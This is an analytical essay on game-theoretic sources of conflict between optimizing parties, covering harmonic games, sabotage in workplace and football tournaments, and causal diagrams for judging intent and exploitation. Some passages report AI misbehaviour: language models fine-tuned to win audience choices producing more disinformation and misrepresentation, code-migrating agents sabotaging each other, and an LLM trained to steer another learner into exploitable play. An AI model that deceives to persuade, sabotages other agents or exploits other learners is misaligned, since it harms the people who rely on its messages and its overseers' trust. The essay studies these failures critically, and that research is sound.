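In a potential game, every change that benefits the party making it also raises the potential. If there are finitely many combinations of choices and the parties move one at a time, these changes must eventually stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, they stop at mutual defection.

Matching pennies is the opposite case. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they don't. The nonstrategic part is zero because each player's payoffs average to zero across its own options, whatever the other player shows. From every combination, one player gains 2 by switching, and these switches form a cycle through all four combinations, for a total gain of 8. The game is entirely harmonic. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. According to *Decomposition of games*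 (2019), the harmonic part of any game has an equilibrium in which every player mixes evenly over all its options.

Over time, parties in a potential game tend to get stuck on one combination of strategies, possibly a bad one, while parties in a harmonic game keep changing their strategies. Candogan and colleagues mention a model of crime deterrence as an example of a harmonic game. Police want to be where the criminals are, and criminals want to be elsewhere.

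Theorems support the prediction about movement. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proved that under one common learning rule, play in a class of harmonic games keeps returning close to where it started. It conjectured that the same holds for the family of rules called "follow the regularized leader", under which a player shifts toward whatever would have worked best so far, with a penalty that discourages it from committing too quickly. Legacci and colleagues proved the conjecture for players who adjust continuously. When players adjust in separate rounds, the standard version can do worse and may end in a perpetual cycle of best replies.

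But the outcome also depends on how the parties learn. Legacci and colleagues show that if players add a step that extrapolates where their payoffs are heading, play converges to an equilibrium in every harmonic game. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, extend this to a broader class that includes all two-player zero-sum games. Their result holds even if players deviate from the rule, as long as the deviations add up to a finite total. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) finds convergence in harmonic games under a much older rule, where each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Under that rule, the averages converge, but the players may keep switching between choices.

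Behavior that settles is weak evidence that the parties' incentives are aligned. Behavior that cycles is better evidence that they are opposed, but only when the parties move one at a time. When they move simultaneously, parties who want the same thing can also cycle, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side several times in a row.

Zero-sum games also don't always cycle. Candogan and colleagues give a zero-sum game that is also a potential game, in which both players have a dominant choice and settle at once. It has the same form as the opposed part of the prisoner's dilemma, with 1 in place of 2.5. Because a game can be both zero-sum and potential, Legacci and colleagues treat harmonic games, not zero-sum games, as the true opposite of potential games.

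Most real cases have both a potential part and a harmonic part. In one of Candogan and colleagues' examples, three drivers choose between two roads. The first tries to avoid the second, the second tries to follow the first, and the third wants to avoid them both. The chase between the first two drivers gives the game a harmonic part, but the game also has a potential part. If a game's harmonic part is small, the game's near-equilibria are close to those of the nearest potential game, so an investigator can work with that simpler game and accept a small error.

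These splits need the parties' payoffs to be in comparable units. If we double the first party's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, its preferences stay the same, but the total around the loop becomes 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. The game now has a harmonic part, although both parties still defect. This matters when one party wants profit and the other wants to fund a charity, because nobody can say how many units of one equal a unit of the other. It is then safer to look only at whether each mover gains or loses. Changing the units can't remove a loop in which every mover gains, as in matching pennies.

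### Would better information have helped?

The commenter who argued that overfishing would persist even with full information granted that Manheim's setting is different, because its agents don't know what the others are doing. The commenter also called accidental steering a new idea, but thought coordination failures looked like a large-scale prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have studied for decades.

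Manheim acknowledged that there is much related work, including research in economics and public policy on how people manage shared resources. He had reservations about using game theory directly because it usually assumes that every party knows what every other party wants, which is rarely true in practice. Game theorists had also told him that their solutions can fail when the problem changes slightly.

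Both accounts describe real failures, and a small calculation can tell them apart. Suppose ten fishing fleets share a stock. An extra boat earns its owner 10 this season and reduces future catches by 20, spread evenly over the ten fleets. The owner gains 10 and loses 2, so adding the boat is profitable. If all ten fleets add a boat, each gains 10 and loses 20. This is a failure of incentive, because the fleets can all know these figures and still add the boats.

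Customers would tolerate ten e-mails a week, but the two sellers together sent twelve because neither knew the total. A seller who could see the total would have had no reason to push it past ten, because its own sales would collapse along with the other's. The sellers would still have to agree on how many e-mails each could send, but neither would want the outcome they got.

The test is whether each party would still do the harmful thing if it knew everything relevant and the others' choices stayed fixed. Publishing the total catch or the total number of e-mails won't be enough if the party would still do it, but may be enough otherwise.

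Some failures involve both missing information and conflicting interests. Fishing communities that learn the total catch may discover that each of them still gains by continuing to fish. Even then the information is useful, because people can't negotiate about a conflict they haven't noticed. Manheim cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people can coordinate to limit overuse only if they notice or anticipate the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism to deal with it.

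Grant-seeking now fails mostly because of researchers' incentives. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma", where each researcher's best strategy is to submit as many proposals as possible, even though more proposals don't increase the total funding. The number of proposals to the US National Science Foundation rose by 40% after 2001, while the success rate fell from 27% in 2002 to 20–22% in 2004–2008. In Schweiger's survey, more than 90% of researchers said they spend too much time preparing proposals, but they keep doing it because anyone who stopped alone would lose funding to the others.

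### Rivals who never model each other

Payoffs show what each party stands to gain or lose, but not how it makes decisions. The learners that Legacci and colleagues study can play matching pennies, where interests are completely opposed, without any model of the other player. They use only a record of what their own options would have earned. The two contest rivals who drove each other's spending from 1 to 25 had no such model either, and knew only each other's current spending. Finding that interests are opposed therefore doesn't establish that any party exploited another.

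A finding of shared interests also doesn't show that the parties ignored each other. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase want the same thing, and each constantly anticipates what the other will do.

One of Manheim's toy models of adversarial optimization shows that payoffs alone don't determine whether one party can exploit another's metric. The victim wants some quantity *x* to be high and the opponent wants it to be low, so their goals are exactly opposed. The victim can't observe *x* and relies on a noisy reading of it. The opponent can see that reading and knows where the noise is greatest, so it can steer the victim toward cases where a high reading is poor evidence that *x* is high. If the opponent couldn't see the victim's metric, the payoffs would be the same, but it couldn't carry out this attack.

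## How relative scoring changes what parties do

Relative scoring means ranking parties or dividing a fixed total among them, so that one party's score depends on how the others do. Rivals in a contest can waste resources worth most of the prize just by outbidding each other. Many real rivals can also make each other do worse.

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, applied this to wages. If a firm pays workers for each unit they produce, a worker who spoils a colleague's work spends effort and earns nothing for it. If the firm instead pays a prize to whoever produces most, which economists call a tournament, a worker only has to finish ahead, so reducing a rival's output by one unit helps as much as producing one more. A bigger prize should therefore bring more work and also more sabotage, which Lazear defined as costly actions by one worker that "adversely affect the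 output of another" (quoted in Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015, *Sabotage in Contests*). Lazear concluded that firms that pay by comparison should narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay somewhat, although a smaller prize also gives people less reason to work.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) uses a version of this argument simple enough to solve by hand. Three agents compete for one winner's prize. Each chooses an effort level *e*, which costs *e*²/70 and adds *e* to its own output. Each also chooses a sabotage level *s*, which costs *s*²/20 and reduces each rival's output by *s*. Luck then raises or lowers each agent's output by up to 60.

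When the agents are level, one more unit of either activity raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/120. If the winner gets 96 more than the losers, that unit is worth 96/120, or 0.8. Each agent adds effort and sabotage until the next unit of either would cost 0.8, which happens at *e* = 28 and *s* = 8. Sabotage by its two rivals then cuts each agent's output by 16 units, to 12. All three still have a one-in-three chance of the prize, so nobody has gained from the sabotage. Effort and sabotage both grow in proportion to the prize gap, so sabotage cancels four-sevenths of the effort whatever the size of the gap.

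### What people did in the laboratory

Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students play this game and some variants of it for 30 rounds, in groups of one employer and three agents. The employer chose the total wage and the gap between winner and losers, which could be zero. In the main version, the instructions avoided loaded words, and the agents picked two numbers called A and B.

Agents put in about 50% more effort in tournaments than under equal pay (37.9 against 24.9) and nearly twice as much sabotage (11.0 against 5.7). Because each agent had two rivals, the extra sabotage cancelled about four-fifths of the extra effort, and average output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0. The employers chose the contracts, so the groups that got tournaments may have differed from those that didn't. But in a regression across all the prize gaps, effort and sabotage also rose with the gap, though less steeply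 than the model predicts.

Sabotage didn't fall to zero under equal pay, even though it cost the saboteur money and couldn't win anything. Some of it may have come from spite or curiosity. Anyone who blames a new ranking for the harm two teams do each other therefore needs to know how much harm they did before the ranking was introduced.

In one variant, the instructions used the words "employer", "employee" and "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 overall, but within tournaments it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance. Naming the act seems to have reduced it most where people had no reason to do it. Agents whose employer chose the higher wage total worked harder but didn't sabotage less. Both responses would please the employer, but working harder improves an agent's chance of winning, while sabotaging less reduces it.

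Letting the group exchange messages had a much larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 and output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. The groups also competed less, because employers who could talk to their agents chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the main version.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in sessions of eight, spend half an hour printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Under the piece rate, each student earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the student with the highest adjusted output also won a $25 bonus. In a third version, pay and the bonus depended partly on counts and quality ratings that the students gave one another. A letter carrier with no stake in the result also counted and rated the envelopes.

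| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor's scores only | Tournament, rivals' scores count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes, carrier's count | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality, carrier's rating | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality, rivals' rating | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised real output about a tenth above the piece-rate level when rivals had no say in the scores, but output fell 13% below that level when they did. Both differences are only marginally significant, but the gap between the two tournaments is clear. Comparing the tournaments is also better because they offered the same prize, whereas the move from piece rate to tournament added both money and a ranking.

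When their scores counted, students credited each other with about two envelopes fewer than the carrier did. They undercounted those who had produced more than they had, so a lead of four envelopes tended to shrink to three. In nine cases, a student reported a rival's output as zero. Chowdhury and Gürtler find the same pattern across the literature, where most sabotage targets the most able competitor.

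Output fell in this experiment without anyone destroying envelopes. The students did less work, apparently because they expected to be cheated. Only 60% of those in the third version expected their rivals to report their output correctly, compared with nearly 90% of all participants. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the drop in output disappeared. But they asked about it only after the students had rated one another, so some answers may reflect what a student had just done to somebody else.

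### Three points for a win

In the mid-1990s FIFA raised the reward for winning a football league match from two points to three, hoping for more attacking play. *Changing rewards in contests* describes this as a move from a zero-sum rule to a non-zero-sum one. The two teams' points from a match had always added up to two, but under the new rule they added up to three if one team won and two if they drew.

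Raising a win from two points to three doubled what a leading team stood to lose from an equaliser. A team that was 1–0 up and let in a goal used to drop from two points to one, and now it dropped from three to one. This could keep rivals hostile even though the metric was no longer zero-sum.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compares how teams played in the league after a new rule changed its rewards with how the same teams played in another competition where the rewards had not changed. Under the new rule, teams attacked more but also did much more to spoil their opponents' play, and the total number of goals didn't change. Teams that were ahead added defenders, scored less and allowed fewer attempts at their own goal. The rule also reduced attendance, which suggests that it did not produce the more entertaining football it was meant to.

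According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the study measured sabotage by yellow cards and by the number of defenders on the pitch. A yellow card usually means that a player has broken the rules to stop an opponent, but defending is a normal part of football, so "sabotage" is too strong a word for some of what was measured. Football teams were also scored against each other long before the change, so the study is evidence about raising the stakes of a contest, but provides little evidence about starting one.

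### Language models trained on the winning message

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to compete for an audience's choice makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign speech for a candidate, and a social media post about a news story. They instructed the models to write persuasive messages that stayed true to the source material.

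For each product, candidate or story, the model being trained wrote two messages. Twenty people, simulated by GPT-4o mini from short character sketches, then read both and each chose one. In the simpler training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on the two messages. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on material it had not seen in training, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for four kinds of harm.

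Gains in the table are the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. Harm rates are percentages of messages. In each pair of gains, the simpler method comes first.

| Task and model | Gains | Harm | Untrained | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08, 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26, 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
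| Elections, Qwen | 2.41, 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | | Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16, 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| | | Populism | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44, 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82, 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
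| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained model had a higher harm rate than the same model before training. The gain in persuasiveness also held with real people. In 925 choices between sales pitches, human participants preferred those of Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

The paper's abstract is less reliable than its tables because it combines results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama trained on winners and the second is for Llama trained with text feedback. The model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs the 4.9-point vote gain of Llama trained with text feedback with the harms of Qwen trained on winners, which produced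 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism but gained only 2.4 points. The Llama model with the 4.9-point gain produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained in one way. These mismatches don't change the direction of the results, but they prevent a reader from using the abstract to compare the size of the gains with the size of the harms.

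The strength of the evidence behind these percentage increases also varies widely. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times, and in two of those passes the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which appeared in every pass. Disinformation here means any figure that is not in the source. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80.

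Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with the simpler method and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its win rate rose. So winning this audience did not require inventing figures. The audience may favour a certain density of numbers, and training may have pushed Llama down towards it and Qwen up, but two models are too few to tell. Qwen's sales pitches fit poorly with the idea of a bargain for a different reason. Training on winners raised their win rate by less than a tenth of a point but increased misrepresentation by more than half.

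El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The competitive gains remained. Populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so some of the harms depend on the audience.

### Was it the rivalry?

El and Zou's design doesn't establish that competition causes the harms they attribute to it, or that it leads to the race to the bottom they warn of. The two messages that compete during training are drafts by the same model, and the instructions never mention a rival. For the model, this is ordinary training on audience preferences, which developers also do when nobody is competing.

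Every trained model in *Moloch's Bargain* learned from a choice between two messages, so the paper cannot separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of optimizing for persuasion. Separating them would require a condition in which audience members see one message at a time and say how likely they are to buy, vote or click "like". The experimenters would train one copy of the model on the highest-rated messages and another on the winners of head-to-head choices, then compare the harms. If both copies became equally dishonest, the cause would be optimizing for persuasion rather than rivalry.

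Rivalry could plausibly increase exaggeration. An honest pitch may satisfy a customer who is only deciding whether to buy, so exaggerating gains nothing, while a customer choosing between two pitches may reward the slightly more exaggerated one however good both are. But exaggeration could also raise a message's score when messages are rated singly on a fine-grained scale, so an experiment is needed to find out whether rivalry makes a difference and how large it is.

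A race would also need rivals that respond to each other, as the two contestants did when they bid each other's spending up to 25. Here each model was trained once, and no rival retrained in response. Firms may well feel forced to train their models like this because their competitors do. That would be a joint failure caused mainly by rivalry, but among the firms, not the models, and El and Zou didn't study firms.

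The models also had no way to hurt a competitor, since each could only write messages promoting its own product, candidate or post. The experiment can therefore show a model neglecting the truth to win, but not sabotaging a rival.

### Outdoing, neglecting and damaging

A party ranked against a rival may do the job better, raise its own score without doing the job any better, or damage the rival. People tend to call all of this "competition", but the three behaviours need different responses. Chowdhury and Gürtler draw a similar line between cheating, where a contestant illegally distorts its own performance, and sabotage, where it lowers someone else's. They add that some acts are both, such as putting an irritant on a boxing glove to sting an opponent's eyes.

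Students in the envelope experiment could do all of these: address more envelopes well, rush and leave the addresses hard to read, or undercount a rival's pile. In the tournament that only the supervisor scored, students produced more and the quality of their work held up, as one would hope when the metric includes quality. That is a point in favour of ranking people when nobody can interfere with anyone else's score.

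An investigator can often separate these cases as the letter carrier did, by measuring each party's work outside the ranking. If a party's official score has risen and the outside measure hasn't, the party has probably neglected the goal. If a rival's official score is lower than the outside measure, somebody may have tampered with the scoring. The case is hardest to diagnose when the outside measure of the rival's work has fallen. The rival may have suffered real damage, or it may have stopped trying because it expected unfair treatment, as many of the students seem to have done.

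Withheld help is also hard to classify. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey in which Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. They also repeat an account that Microsoft employees, when the company ranked them against their colleagues, kept information to themselves so that others would not get ahead. But a worker who has become busier also helps less, so it helps to check whom the worker stopped helping. If the worker still has time for people outside the ranking, a shortage of time is a poor explanation.

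Damage between parties doesn't prove that anyone ranked them. Anthropic's three code-migrating agents turned to sabotage because their instructions were incompatible, even though nobody scored them against one another.

Even deliberate damage can be crude, requiring no prediction of what a rival will do. The agents who picked a number B took the same amount off both rivals, whatever either rival chose. They saw everyone's output after each round but didn't need that information to do the damage. The students who undercounted envelopes were deceiving whoever worked out the pay, and their false counts would have cost the victim just as much if the victim had never reacted.

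## Judging whether a party works through another's response

An exploiter gains from how another party responds, whereas the students who undercounted a rival's envelopes did not need the rival to react. To identify exploitation, an investigator therefore has to find out what part the other party's response played in the suspected exploiter's choice.

### Four ways to take a rival into account

Suppose two hardware shops are across the street from each other. One of them can set prices from its own costs and sales, treating the other shop as fixed. It can match the price its rival posted yesterday. It can cut prices to clear old stock, while predicting that the rival will follow within a week. Or it can cut prices because it expects the rival to follow, hoping the rival runs out of cash first.

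In the last two cases the shop makes the same prediction and the same price cut. But if the rival did nothing, a shop clearing stock would be happier, while a shop that hopes to ruin the rival would be wasting its money.

A party exploits another only if it acts because of the response it will produce. A shop that ignores its rival, copies it or cuts prices despite how the rival will respond may still do the rival a lot of harm, but the shop's gain doesn't come from the rival's choices.

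Even acting to get a response from another party is often harmless. A shop might announce that it will close on Mondays so that its rival stays open then and closes on Tuesdays. Both owners get a day off, and customers can find a shop open every day.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) similarly ranks learning programs by how much they take into account about others. Some ignore the other parties, and some discard old experience to track recent behaviour. Others prepare for a particular type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent they face, or reason about how that opponent reasons about them. This ranking can't distinguish between the two price-cutting shops, because they know exactly the same things.

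*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) shows that the same method can train a model to exploit another learner or to improve their joint result. A small language model, the "shaper", was trained against a second model that treated its opponent as fixed. The second model updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games, on its total reward. The shaper's training therefore rewarded moves for their effect on what the other model learned. In competitive games, including matching pennies, the shaper steered the other model into exploitable choices. In a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the same training improved the pair's combined result.

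A simple rule can also belong at the top of the ladder if somebody chose it for its effect on others. Tit-for-tat, which won a well-known tournament of programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Following the rule requires no prediction, but a programmer may choose it because it discourages the other side from defecting. The investigator therefore has to examine both the rule and whoever chose it.

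### Reading the reasons off a diagram

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what reasons a party can have for caring which option it picks. They used diagrams with boxes for decisions, circles for facts that nobody in the game decides, and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a box shows what the decider knows when choosing. Other arrows show what influences what.

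They found four patterns, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an online marketplace ranks tool sellers by average customer rating. Its goal is for customers to get good tools, and it uses the rating as its metric. A seller wants a high rating because the top place brings sales. The seller knows how good its tools are, but the marketplace doesn't.

The diagram has a circle for the quality of the tools, with arrows to the rating, to the marketplace's payoff and to the seller's profit (buyers return bad tools for refunds). An arrow runs from the rating to the marketplace's listing decision, which has arrows to the marketplace's payoff and the seller's profit. Each of the seller's choices has its own box, and an investigator can follow the arrows out of it.

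**Direct effect.** The seller packs its tools more carefully, so fewer break in the post and it pays fewer refunds. A path runs from the packing decision to the seller's profit without passing through anyone else's decision.

**Manipulation** here means any attempt to influence someone by changing their payoff, whether or not it is sinister. The seller does this by offering the marketplace a higher commission. One path runs from the offer through the listing decision to the seller's profit. Another runs from the offer to the marketplace's payoff without passing through the listing decision, and this gives the marketplace a reason to respond.

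**Signalling.** The seller offers a money-back guarantee, which costs little only if the tools are good. The path runs from the tools' quality, which the seller knows and the marketplace would like to know, through the guarantee and the listing decision to the seller's profit. The fact being signalled must matter to both parties, or the sender would have no reason to let it affect the message.

**Revealing or denying.** The seller asks only pleased customers to leave ratings. The diagram now has arrows to the rating from both the request and the quality of the tools. The marketplace sees only the rating, so it can't tell whether a high one reflects good tools or selective requests. The rating would have been more informative if the seller had asked every customer.

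Pfeffer and Gal prove that these four patterns cover every case in which a party cares about its decision, provided that no party bases its actions on information that doesn't affect its payoff. They also prove that wherever a pattern appears, some set of payoffs would make the party care. An investigator who finds only direct effects can therefore rule out exploitation under that assumption. Finding another pattern shows only that there was an opportunity for exploitation.

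Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, apply the patterns to an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. They argue that employees whose decisions show manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying are more likely suspects, and that the diagram also shows which reports might contain fabrications. The investigator doesn't need to know anyone's exact payoffs. But an honest analyst whose reports influence a superior will often show the same patterns, so the method is better for choosing whom to check than for assigning blame.

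The assumption about irrelevant information can also hide a case where one party works through another's response. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a card game in which player A sees whether a card is high, medium or low and sends a message to player B, who wins money by guessing it correctly. A gets $10, $5 or $1 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. A has no reason to let the message depend on the card, so the method treats A's decision as irrelevant and B guesses at random, which gives A $5.33 on average. In another equilibrium, A always says "high", B always believes it and A always gets $10. B loses nothing, since any guess is right a third of the time. A gains through B's response, but the simplified diagram doesn't show this.

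The patterns correspond roughly to Manheim's five modes of failure:

| Manheim's mode | Closest pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Direct effect | Each seller e-mails customers to raise its own clicks |
| Coordination failure | Direct effect | A higher bid captures more telescope time |
| Adversarial optimization | Manipulation, or revealing and denying | A chess engine picks openings that its rival plays badly |
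| Input spoofing and filtering | Signalling, or revealing and denying | A seller posts fake reviews or discourages honest ones |
| Goal co-option | Depends on what the opponent controls | An intruder changes a program's rewards, or alters its output |

Goal co-option fits this distinction worst. An intruder who changes a program's reward is manipulating it in Pfeffer and Gal's sense. But if the intruder instead intercepts the program's output and replaces it, the program doesn't need to respond, so this counts as a direct effect even though it is plainly an attack.

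### A metric that is useless on its own

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model in which one party gains entirely through another's selection. They name it after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In the model, the regulator has a goal G_R and the agent has a goal G_A. Their metrics are:

- M_R = G_R + X
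- M_A = G_A × X

X is an error in the regulator's metric, M_R. The agent knows M_R, selects states where M_A is high, and leaves the regulator to select from the rest by M_R.

Suppose a foundation scores grant proposals, and the score is the project's merit plus X, the polish of the writing. A consultant decides which proposals to submit. Some projects would bring the consultant work later, and others would take work away. There are four equally common proposals of equal merit, one for each combination of benefit to the consultant (+2 or −2) and polish (+2 or −2). The consultant's metric is +4 when the signs match and −4 when they don't.

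The consultant submits the two proposals that score +4, a polished proposal for a helpful project and a clumsy proposal for a harmful one. Their average value to the consultant is zero, the same as for the original four. But the foundation then funds the polished one, and the consultant gains 2.

The general case gives the same result. Let G_R, X and G_A be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before anyone selects, the covariance between the agent's goal and its metric is the average of G_A² × X. Because G_A and X are independent, that average is 1 × 0, so the correlation is zero.

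Now suppose the regulator keeps the top 5% of states by M_R. This cut depends only on G_R and X, so G_A still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the states that remain, and is still independent of X. Within that group:

- the covariance of G_A and M_A is the average of X
- the variance of M_A is the average of X²
- the correlation is the average of X divided by the square root of the average of X²

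M_R has a standard deviation of √2, and the top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.063 standard deviations above the mean, so M_R averages 2.917 in this group. X and G_R contribute equally to M_R, so X averages half that, or 1.459. X equals half of M_R plus an independent remainder with variance 0.5. The average of M_R² in the group is 8.786, so the average of X² is 8.786/4 + 0.5, or 2.696. Its square root is 1.642, and the correlation is 1.459/1.642, or about 0.89.

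The agent's metric therefore goes from worthless to very good without the agent changing it. Manheim calls such a metric "purely parasitic". If the foundation drew lots, the consultant would gain nothing from choosing proposals this way.

The starting correlation is zero only if X has mean zero, but Manheim and Garrabrant write X with a general mean μ. If μ were 1, the correlation would be 0.71 before the regulator did anything, and the metric would be worth using on its own.

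The agent can work through the regulator's response without selecting hard. Suppose it only discards states where G_A and X have opposite signs. Without the regulator, G_A still averages zero. But 97.5% of the states that pass the regulator's cutoff have a positive X, so G_A averages 0.76 across the states that pass. Fewer states pass, but G_R still averages 1.46 in those that do, so the regulator loses little. If the agent instead keeps only states where M_A is at least 1, about one in ten, more of them pass the same cutoff because of a large X, and the average of G_R falls to about 1.18. The agent works through the regulator's response in both cases, but only the harder selection makes that response serve the regulator's goal less well.

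### Switching off the response

The model suggests a practical test. Would this party still act this way if the other party stopped optimizing, or could not respond?

If the marketplace listed sellers alphabetically, the tool seller would stop asking only pleased customers for ratings, but it would still pack carefully because it pays for breakages. The power plant owner who times maintenance to move prices would gain nothing from the timing if the grid's software stopped adjusting prices. But each of the two sellers who sent too many e-mails would have sent six a week whether or not the other sent any.

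The test also gives a sensible result for the $23 million book. If profnath had fixed its price for good, bordeebook would probably still have charged 27% more than profnath, since it seems to have planned to buy profnath's copy whenever an order came in. By contrast, a buyer who quoted false prices to get a discount would have no reason to if the seller's prices were fixed.

The answer depends on whose response the investigator switches off. The students who undercounted envelopes didn't need their rivals to react, but they would have had no financial reason to undercount if the experimenters had ignored their counts when setting pay. The undercounting therefore worked through the experimenters' response, although the rival lost the money.

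A precaution can fail the test too. A shopkeeper who locks the door at night would stop if thieves gave up stealing. But the shopkeeper would welcome that, whereas the consultant would be worse off if the foundation switched to a lottery. So an investigator should also ask whether the party would be worse off without the response.

Evidence can come from times when the response was missing, such as an outage of the ranking program or a month when the foundation had no money to award. The party has to know about the interruption, or it may carry on out of habit. It also has to expect the interruption to last. A seller may keep collecting flattering ratings through a one-day outage because they will count again tomorrow. Other parties may also change their behaviour. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal diagrams to several parties because the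 effect of a change depends on how everyone adapts their strategy to it.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention with a similar thought experiment. Someone intends an outcome of an action if another action would have been just as good for them, had it been certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were certain of the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

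They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the agent's own payoff. Steps towards the final goal count as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans.

The seller that asks only pleased customers for ratings intends the inflated rating, because it would stop choosing whom to ask if it were certain of a high rating anyway. But it doesn't intend customers to be disappointed with their tools, because it would want the top place just as much if those customers were certain to be disappointed by another seller's tools. The seller therefore distorts the marketplace's metric as a means, and harms the marketplace's goal as a side effect. An investigator who asked only whether the seller wanted to harm the marketplace would wrongly clear the seller. Its conduct should count as exploitation if it used the marketplace's misdirected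 optimization as its means and the marketplace's goal suffered.

This distinction depends on how finely the investigator draws the diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the diagram has separate variables for hitting the person and the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they intend the death too.

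The law has a broader concept, called oblique or indirect intent, for side effects that someone foresees as almost certain. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) sets out to add it to definitions like these. A seller who knew that its tools usually broke would have oblique intent towards the disappointed customers.

Mixed motives cause a different problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and that either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if it could affect only one of them, so a test that removes one motive at a time finds that he intended neither death. They solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if the bomb couldn't affect any of them. A plant owner may need a repair and also expect it to raise prices. If either reason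 would have been enough, the owner would do the repair even without the price rise, and would pass the simple test. The investigator has to ask what the owner would have done without either reason.

Ward and colleagues also offer a version that needs only behaviour. An observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent acts differently. The result matches the agent's actual reasons if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but most people and programs are unlikely to meet both conditions. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. Switching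 off a response can similarly change other things, and behaviour that a system learned in training needs further checks.

### Responses that do no harm

Ordinary bargaining depends on the other party's response. A customer may walk away from a market stall only in the hope that the stallholder will call out a lower price. If the stallholder does so and still makes a profit, neither party's optimization has worked against their own goal.

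Harmless and deceptive acts can also have the same pattern in the diagram. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example in which an employer hires a worker for two tasks in turn without knowing whether the worker is good or bad. The employer manipulates the worker by offering more money, which makes high effort more attractive. A bad worker can manipulate the employer by working hard on the first task to earn a good offer for the second. A good worker does the same to signal real ability. The employer may also make only a moderate first offer, because a generous one could get high effort from either type and reveal little about the worker.

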